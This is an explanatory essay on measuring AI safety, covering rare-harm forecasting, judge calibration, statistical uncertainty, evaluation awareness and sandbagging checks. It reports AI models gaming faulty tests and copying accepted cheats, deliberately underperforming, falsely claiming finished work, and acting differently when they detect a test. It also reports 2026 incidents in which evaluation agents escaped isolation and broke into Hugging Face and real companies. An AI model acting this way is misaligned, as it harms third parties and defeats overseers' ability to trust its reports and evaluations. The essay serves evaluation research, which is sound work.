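Testers can learn more from a test that finds no harmful responses if they measure how close each response came to being harmful. A query may produce a harmful act once in a million tries, so a tester who runs it once will almost certainly not see one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing harm instead of just counting harmful responses. They found that the highest probability in a sample of queries grows predictably as the sample gets larger.

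Suppose the worst query among 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the worst among 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the worst among 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst among 100,000 will have a chance of about one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues' forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. They covered power-seeking actions as well as help with dangerous chemistry, which falls under safeguard evaluations.

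*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to calculate the chance that at least one of n future queries will be riskier than some level τ:

P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ) is the share of queries whose chance of producing harm is at or below τ. If 99.9% of queries have less than a 1% chance of producing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 queries will have a chance of 1% or more. The researchers tested their forecasts by estimating risk from 30% of 7,725 queries and predicting it for the other 70%, which is much easier than forecasting from a few thousand queries to billions.

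Both methods need test queries that resemble future ones, which a developer can get by replaying real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. It uses the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will give them after release, and can then check the forecast. The conversations supply realistic weights w(x) for the propensity formula, so the tester doesn't have to guess how common each situation is.

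The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from real use.

The forecasts did fairly well. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the replay forecast was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than a forecast from deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 cases. These numbers are small, and a method no better than the previous model's rate would be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time by chance.

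Replaying past conversations works better for testing chatbots than agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its last command did, and the files and websites from the original conversation may have changed or disappeared. Replay also can't show how people will use a new model once they discover that it can do more. Outsiders can't replay private conversations because they don't have access to them. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the developer.

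### When agents see each other's work

All these calculations treat each agent separately, but agents increasingly work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. About 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

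Among Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted but didn't ask agents to cheat. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. The odds ratio is about 12.6.

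The effect was even larger when agents saw in the record that a colleague's cheating had been accepted. Of these agents, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A low rate for single agents can therefore greatly understate the rate for a team. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of cheating alone, so that on average one cheats. If they instead work for two rounds and can all see the first round's results, there is a 63% chance that at least one cheats in the first round. If 94% of agents cheat after seeing a cheat that the automatic check accepted, the expected number of cheats in the second round is about 60. The zero-event bound also fails here, because it assumes that one agent's behaviour doesn't affect another's.

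An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents may copy a cheat because they take an "accepted" label as permission, or because they learn from the record how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. Both probably contribute, since agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but many copied it without that label.

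Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission had an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The cheating didn't always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

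Models differed greatly. In all 84 runs where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, which puts an upper bound of about 3.6% on its cheating rate in that setting. Vaid notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

These experiments don't show how often cheating would spread in a real company, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and an honest agent had to accept failure in every problem with a faulty test. Unwanted behaviour does seem to have spread among agents in a real incident in 2026, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly it spread. Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models let agents see one another's graded work. Anthropic acknowledges that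 its automated audit of the 5.1 model covered situations with several agents relatively thinly.

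## Scoring answers and stating uncertainty

Any rate of success or harm depends on the rule for deciding which transcripts count. A rule can be easy to apply and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures what the tester says it measures.

Anthropic's November 2026 guidance gives conversations about suicide as an example of the problem. A model that refuses every question on the subject would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it wouldn't support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. Simply declining to engage with such a user "is, itself, a failure", according to the guidance as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

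Readers can also mistake a score on one task for evidence of a related skill. For example, Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol doesn't show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The experiment may have failed because of a contaminated sample or poor technique, and checking the protocol would not reveal either.

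### What to count

Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a practice network and retrieve a file. The agent writes a working attack on the first machine and then gets stuck. A capability evaluation that scores completed tasks records a failure. A safeguard evaluation records a success for the user, who now has a working attack. A propensity evaluation shouldn't count the transcript, because the user asked for the break-in.

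Tests for unprompted harmful behaviour have to define the harmful act specifically enough for a judge to identify it in a transcript. OpenAI tests its GPT-6.2 models for acts such as attacking infrastructure outside the authorised task or carrying out another agent's unauthorised request. If the tester asked only whether the agent was "misaligned", each judge would have to invent a definition.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends splitting a complicated standard into separate pass-or-fail questions. For a conversation with someone in crisis, the questions might be whether the model withheld details of methods, acknowledged the person's distress and suggested human help. The checklist also recommends reporting results at each level of severity, so that many mild failures don't obscure a few grave ones.

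### Paired requests

A paired set, like the one Knight and colleagues used, matches each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, one user might ask for methods of self-harm and another about research on suicide prevention. If the tester gives credit only when the model handles both correctly, a model that always refuses or always helps scores zero.

The harmful and harmless requests in each pair should closely resemble each other. If alarming words appear in all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, a model can score well just by reacting to those words.

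Anthropic reported both kinds of error in its late-2025 tests on suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests. The low refusal rate shows that the model did not score well on the risky messages by refusing everything.

### Conversations of several turns

People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model can handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. Anthropic tested its models on single messages, on longer conversations, and on continuing real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly.

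| Share of appropriate responses | Single message, clear risk | Several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.5 did only 1.4 percentage points better than Opus 4.1 on single messages, but 30 points better on conversations of several turns.

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If Opus 4.5 had an independent 98.6% chance of handling each message correctly, it would get through 11 messages without a mistake about 86% of the time, which matches its score. The same calculation gives Opus 4.1 about 73%, well above its actual 56%, so it probably handled later messages less reliably than the first. The longer conversations also used a different scoring standard, which covered such things as whether the model asked clarifying questions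 and offered resources without being overbearing.

Opus 4.5 scored higher on the third test than on the second, although Anthropic describes the third as harder. Percentages from tests with different scoring rules aren't on a common scale, so comparing models within a column is more reliable than comparing results across columns.

Anthropic also ran these tests without the standing instructions it uses on its chat site. The scores therefore describe the model's own tendencies, and the 86% doesn't estimate how often the chat site handles such conversations well. Anthropic's checklist calls for testing the chatbot itself when the claim is about the chatbot.

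### Validating a model judge

To check whether a model judge is reliable, the tester has experts label a sample of transcripts and compares their labels with the judge's scores. The tester then reads the disagreements, revises the judge's instructions and tests them on newly labelled transcripts, because the revised instructions may work only on the original sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and to use the same grader and criteria for every model they compare. Anthropic's checklist warns against letting a model grade its own answers or those of related models.

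Overall agreement with the experts can be very misleading. If 0.5% of transcripts are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with perfect experts 99.5% of the time. The tester needs to know both the share of harmful transcripts the judge catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It scores 10,000 transcripts from a model whose true rate of harm is 0.5%.

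| | Transcripts | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

The judge reports a rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true rate. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.25%, the reported rate falls only to 2.22%, and a reader would see only a slight improvement.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but it works equally well for harm:

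true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5%. Without the correction, an imperfect judge makes low rates look too high and high rates look too low. For this judge, the switch from too high to too low happens at a true rate of about 17%.

The correction requires a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the tester checks 200 harmless transcripts and finds four false alarms, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. With the same 244 flags, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean that 1.6% of transcripts were harmful, while a rate of 2.44% would mean that none were. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate intervals that include uncertainty about both the judge and the test sample. They suggest first labelling a few harmful and a few harmless transcripts to work out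 where further labels would help most. When harm is this rare, nearly all of the further labels should go to harmless transcripts.

Having experts read all 244 flagged transcripts may be easier than estimating the false-alarm rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, which would take about 12,000 labelled transcripts. The experts would find the 45 real cases, and dividing 45 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 50 real cases in total.

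The experts make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that testers who treat human labels as the truth measure only how well the judge agrees with the humans. When harm is rare, even a small human error rate can badly distort the result. If the experts in the example recognised every harmful transcript but also labelled 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they would label about 150 transcripts harmful when only 50 really were. The judge would flag about 47 of those 150, so it would appear to catch 31% of harmful transcripts, although it really catches 90%.

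Experts disagree on some questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Even so, the estimated agreement between researchers and the final labels was 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, which looks better when compared with 77% than with 100%. Discussion and filtering make labels more consistent, but filtering also removes the borderline cases where a judge most needs testing.

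### Who is asking

The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Skipping meals for a day does most people little harm but can be dangerous for someone taking insulin. *Safe for Whom?* argues that safety scores should take account of the user. In its main experiment, OpenAI's o3 model judged health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. It scored each answer once for a generic user and once for a specific person described in a profile written by people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice.

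The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Including up to five facts about the user in the question, so that the model could adapt its advice, didn't fully close the gap.

A profile full of debts and illnesses might make a judge expect danger regardless of the advice. Scores for the least vulnerable users stayed the same or rose, so adding a profile can't alone explain the drop. But the researchers hadn't formally validated the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

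An average can hide low scores for vulnerable users. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable and gets answers scored 3, while everyone else gets answers scored 5, the average is 4.8. Testers should report the groups separately. Marking a model down over facts the user never mentioned makes sense if the score is meant to estimate harm, since the person is just as badly off either way, but it would be unfair if the score were meant to judge the model's conduct. A model can often reduce harm and improve its conduct by asking a question before it gives advice.

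### How precise a score is

A score from a sample of tasks is uncertain even if the judge is perfect. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the score on similar tasks, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may be no better.

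One model can be better than another even if their intervals overlap. Suppose the second model gets 91 right, including all 83 that the first one did. The intervals still overlap, but if the models were equally good, the eight questions on which they differ would all favour the same model less than 1% of the time. When two models have answered the same questions, testers should compare their results question by question.

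Anthropic's checklist suggests a rough minimum of 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-message tests. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 items and three with 1,000.

The items have to be distinct because repeated runs of one scenario tend to give the same result. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always cheats in two of them and never in the rest. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent gives a cheating rate of 10%, plus or minus 1.3 points. But the tester has only 20 independent observations, and two out of 20 gives an interval of about 3% to 30%.

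Most cases are less extreme. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, and each scenario has m runs, the number of independent runs that would give the same information is:

effective sample = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
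| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 714 |

Using ten times as many scenarios helps a great deal, even with the same total number of runs, although writing 180 more good scenarios is expensive. Running the original 20 scenarios ten times as often adds almost nothing, unless the claim concerns only those 20.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. NIST instead used statistical models to estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation comes from each source, and tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Testers can use these estimates to see whether more items or more runs would make the result more precise.

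### What to publish

To let others interpret a test and, where possible, repeat it, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wants evaluators to report:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of user or attacker it represents
- the exact model version, settings and standing instructions
- where the tasks came from, when they were written and in which languages
- how the score is calculated, including the version and prompt of any model judge
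- how far people checked the automatic scores
- confidence intervals and known limitations
- the tester's relationship with the developer

Evaluators should also report the number of distinct scenarios and the number of runs per scenario separately, because the total number of runs alone can't show how much information the test contains.

Official guidance is most detailed for automated question sets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, Japan and the United States, excludes safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, agents and uplift studies from its document. Deciding what to count is hardest in these excluded areas.

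Some details shouldn't be public. A set of questions and answers about making weapons is dangerous, and a full account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers. Publishing every test question also risks contamination. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests publishing a description of how evaluators made and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and giving the sensitive details only to the developer or to trusted bodies such as government institutes. Most readers then have to take the result on trust, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer repeat the test.

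## When a model recognises that it is being tested

A model may behave differently once it recognises a test, so a tester can score every transcript correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The first evidence that models recognise tests was anecdotal. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus began reasoning about being tested during an information-retrieval task, and that the later Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised the exact purpose of an alignment test.

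By late 2025, some test results were unusable because models recognised that they were being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour. A LessWrong thread by Ivanov reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model showed strong evaluation awareness.

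### The effect on each kind of test

A model that recognises a capability test may still do its best. Its score suffers only if it also has a reason to do badly, for example because it has read that the developer will remove any dangerous ability the test finds. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in a staged test, GPT-5 deliberately did badly to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal.

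In a propensity evaluation, recognition can distort the result even if the model has nothing to gain, because the test is meant to find out what the model does when it takes the situation to be real. If the model recognises the test in a share s of runs, the measured rate of harm is:

measured rate = s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀

Here r₁ is the rate of harm when the model recognises the test, and r₀ is the rate when it doesn't. Suppose r₀ is 1% and the model never causes harm when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of runs, the measured rate is 0.7%, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 95% of runs, the measured rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate the tester wanted to know.

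A model is unlikely to recognise tests equally often in every scenario. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Sonnet 5, the model voiced some suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios, which matter most because they test for the gravest harms. If all of those transcripts came from the most extreme tenth of scenarios, the model would have voiced suspicion in about 60% of the transcripts from that tenth.

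Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic now audits its models for whether they do harm when convinced that they are in a simulation. It found Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 significantly less likely to do such harm than Claude Mythos 5.

Whether a model recognises a test matters less in a safeguard evaluation with an active attacker. A model might refuse more firmly if it suspects a test, but a real attacker's requests look much like a tester's, so the model should be similarly suspicious of them. A successful attack also reveals a weakness whether or not the model suspected a test. For example, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, a result that would be just as worrying if the model had known it was being tested.

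### Three ways to measure recognition

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can check that reasoning for comments about being tested. The judge needs a scale, because "this might be a test" is weaker evidence than "they're testing how I respond". *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale that separates hedged remarks from clear and confident recognition. Recognition rates from studies that use different scales may not be comparable.

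This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced less awareness of being tested than its predecessor. In a passage quoted by Forkast, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware, or its awareness might be less visible to evaluators. Because the model reasons about grading criteria more often than its predecessor, Forkast concludes that it has learned to keep its awareness internal. But if Apollo could read that reasoning, it isn't evidence that the model hides anything.

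Even visible reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a model whose reasoning about how it would be graded became so elaborate that researchers had trouble telling whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

Testers can ask a model directly whether a transcript looks like a test by adding a question at the end. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5 to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation, and averaged three answers. This can reveal suspicion that the model never voiced. But being asked may also cause the suspicion, because the model may start looking for signs of a test. A model that was hiding its suspicion could also give a false answer.

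**Readings of internal activity.** A *probe* measures a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers inside it as it processes text. To build one, researchers can record this activity on prompts that involve a concept, such as being tested, and on similar prompts that don't. The difference between the two sets of recordings gives a direction, and the probe measures how strongly the activity on a new transcript points that way.

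A probe can detect that a model suspects it is being tested even when the model doesn't say so, but it may also respond to something that often accompanies tests, such as artificial-sounding prose. Anthropic used three probes on Sonnet 5 and derived one of them from a single pair of sentences. With so few examples, that probe could easily also respond to features specific to those sentences.

Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as an *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models and found an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round, so it can't reliably classify a single transcript. The probe results also show only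 that the model's internal activity differs between tests and real use, not that this difference affects what the model does.

Larger models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew with model size according to a power law, though it studied models much smaller than today's best. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, readings of the model's internals suggested that it suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts.

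### When the measures disagree

Anthropic used both probes and direct questions to see whether Sonnet 5 could tell three kinds of audit scenario from real coding sessions.

| Scenario | Probes | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Built from a real session | no separation | some separation |
| Invented, but with real tools in a sandbox | less than for fully simulated scenarios | no separation |
| Invented, with every tool result simulated | most separation | most separation |

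The fully simulated scenarios were the easiest to recognise as tests on both measures, so that result is fairly solid. Which of the other two kinds scored as more realistic depended on the measure.

Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the real sessions it used for comparison. It compared the scenarios built from real sessions with the original transcripts, which Sonnet 5 hadn't written. It compared the invented scenarios with Sonnet 5's own internal sessions. The original transcripts got higher awareness scores than Sonnet 5's own sessions from the probes, but lower scores from the direct question. The probes may therefore have failed to distinguish the scenarios built from real sessions from the original transcripts partly because those transcripts also scored high. Comparing all three kinds of scenario with the same set of real sessions would help, although those sessions would then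 resemble some scenarios less closely.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

In the sandbagging condition, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by including information that high scores might lead the developer to block the model's release or make it unlearn the tested ability. The comparison condition included no such reason.

The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions in both conditions, and 99.6% on a third test in which it had an incentive to score below 50%. Apollo said GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

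But on the third test, 52% of the samples in the sandbagging condition contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with none of the comparison samples. In some samples, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". The text that gave the model a reason to underperform evidently also made it suspicious. This is hard to avoid, because a model has to know about an incentive to respond to it.

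OpenAI considers the model's behaviour reassuring but its awareness a reason for caution. The results rule out the simple explanation that the model answered honestly only when it said it suspected a test. It answered 0.4% of the questions wrongly, so even if all those errors fell in the 48% of samples without moderate signs of awareness, its accuracy in those samples would still be about 99.2%.

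The model may have recognised the test in the other samples without saying so. It may also have worked out that this test rewarded honest effort, in which case the result wouldn't tell us what it would do in an ordinary virology test with no mention of consequences. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag whenever it has an obvious incentive, but much weaker evidence that it would never do so.

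Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 voiced at least moderate awareness that it was being tested in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. More awareness didn't always come with better behaviour. On an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Either GPT-5.5 didn't recognise this task as a test, or it did and still made the false claim.

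### What Anthropic concludes about its models

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models. It describes the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest", but says the trend is worth watching closely. Mythos 5.1, released in September, voiced awareness about as often as previous models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that the company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.

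The company's August 2026 *Risk Report*, published between these releases, claims that evaluation awareness only partially undermines alignment assessments. At about this time, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations rather than to evaluation awareness.

The risk rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Thezvi reports that Anthropic considers some of its claims weaker for this model because it is more capable, including the group that contains the claim about awareness. Anthropic responds that its conclusions had more support than they needed. That may be true, but the argument gets weaker each time Anthropic uses it, unless new evidence replaces what was lost.

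### Building tests from real work

The most direct remedy is to make tests look less like tests. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic based some scenarios on real coding sessions, including 86 that began with a session in which a model would have had an especially good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work.

Anthropic's results suggest that basing scenarios on real transcripts makes them more realistic, but the company acknowledges that some high-stakes situations have no such transcripts. A developer has plenty of records of agents fixing code, but probably none of an agent deciding whether to shut down a power station. Testers have to invent that scenario, and models recognise invented scenarios as tests more easily.

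Testers can also leave out runs in which the model says it suspects a test. Anthropic did this when choosing the main case studies for a post on its alignment science blog, but warned that it was far from enough. The model may still have been suspicious in the remaining runs without saying so. If it tends to voice suspicion in the most tempting scenarios, removing those runs leaves mostly milder ones.

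### Comparing tests with real use

A model that behaves much better in tests than in real use may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations makes this comparison easier, because real conversations contain few signs of a test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the method to its internal coding agents. The new model seemed slightly more misaligned than earlier ones in most categories, but OpenAI found no severe misalignment. OpenAI notes that traffic changes over time and that the full range of real contexts is hard to recreate.

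Ordinary traffic also contains few chances to do something catastrophic. A model that would misbehave only when the stakes were very high could have the same low rate of harm in ordinary tests and in ordinary use. Matching rates are therefore good evidence about common failures, such as false reports of finished work, but not about rare and serious ones.

Researchers can also vary how much monitoring a scenario describes. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in their study of twelve factors, and the prospect of human review was not among the four with the largest effects. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that thinks the whole scenario is a test has no reason to believe a statement that nobody will check its work.

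### Changing the signs of awareness inside the model

In *steering*, researchers change the model's internal activity while it works, using a direction like the one in a probe. They can weaken the signs of test awareness, run the same scenario again and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This comes closer to measuring cause and effect than counting remarks does, because the scenario stays the same.

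*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, presents this as a reason not to take good test results at face value. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tried inhibiting the internal signs of awareness.

Steering depends on having found the right direction. If the direction also represents caution, weakening it could make the model more reckless even if test awareness had no effect. If it captures only part of the model's awareness, the model may still recognise the test, and its behaviour won't change much. A sensible control is to steer just as strongly in several unrelated directions. If harmful behaviour increases as much with those, the increase probably comes from disturbing the model in general.

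### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Testers can look for sandbagging by reading transcripts of capability evaluations for signs that the model held back. Anthropic did a light version of this for Sonnet 5 and found no sandbagging that would have affected its results. In the clearest case, a helpful-only version considered giving a superficial answer to a biology task that it thought was probably a benchmark or a safety test, but later decided to try harder. Anthropic found no sandbagging in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1.

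A reviewer can catch a model that writes about holding back, or one whose mistakes are oddly convenient. But a model that deliberately gives a mediocre answer without saying so looks the same as one that doesn't know a better answer. Fine-tuning the model on good answers is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

Outside testers can do these checks only if the developer gives them enough access. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Without that access, Apollo would have seen GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores but not the statements in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators should also have access to models' internals, and notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

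### Does a small effect reassure?

Recognising a test has mostly had a limited measured effect on models' behaviour. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on Opus 4.6, which generally behaved more safely when it suspected a test, and the effect on Sonnet 5 was only modest. These models may behave much the same whether or not they recognise a test, but a model with a serious hidden problem and enough skill to disguise it would also show a small effect.

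How much a small effect should reassure anyone depends on how often the measurement would expose a disguised problem. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a hidden problem afterwards = odds before × P(small effect | hidden problem) / P(small effect | no hidden problem)

As a made-up example, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that a model without one would show a small effect 90% of the time.

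| Chance of a small effect if there is a hidden problem | Chance of a hidden problem after seeing a small effect |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 45% | 2.6% |
| 9% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the measurement can't distinguish the two cases, so the result gives no evidence either way. In the last row, the measurement would usually expose the problem, so a small effect is very reassuring. Anthropic and its critics disagree mostly about which row is closest to the truth.

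Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the claim that a model's awareness of being tested only partially undermines the assessments. He thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, and it means the assessments are least reliable for the models they are meant to detect. A model with nothing to hide has little reason to change its behaviour when it recognises a test, so a small effect in such models is weak evidence that the effect would be small in a dangerous one.

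An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have caught the model if it had been consistently pursuing harmful goals. The author thinks much of the evidence for this is weak, including the evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't capable enough to evade monitoring.

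Researchers could test which row applies by training a model to misbehave only when it takes a situation to be real, then giving it to testers who don't know what it does. If steering and transcript review expose most such models, a small effect in an ordinary model is much more informative. As with password-locked models, planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so researchers would learn more from failing to find them than from succeeding.

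The Redwood author nevertheless agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusions about Mythos Preview, largely because of prior beliefs about models of this kind rather than the tests. That is reasonable for now, but those beliefs rest on experience with less capable models. The author warns that the same gaps in the argument might invalidate assessments of future models.

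## When capability tests led to unprompted harm: the incidents of 2026

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each reported that models had acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity evaluations. These were capability evaluations, so the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. They had told the models to attack a practice target, but had not told them to attack anyone else.

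### The incidents

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models were attempting ExploitGym, the hacking test, without direct internet access, and most of them were supposed to work separately. They found ways to contact one another and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them cheat. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

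Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scoring program would check their method, and they attacked mainly to find clues about how the program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program did not check their method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

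The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online.

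- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
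- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

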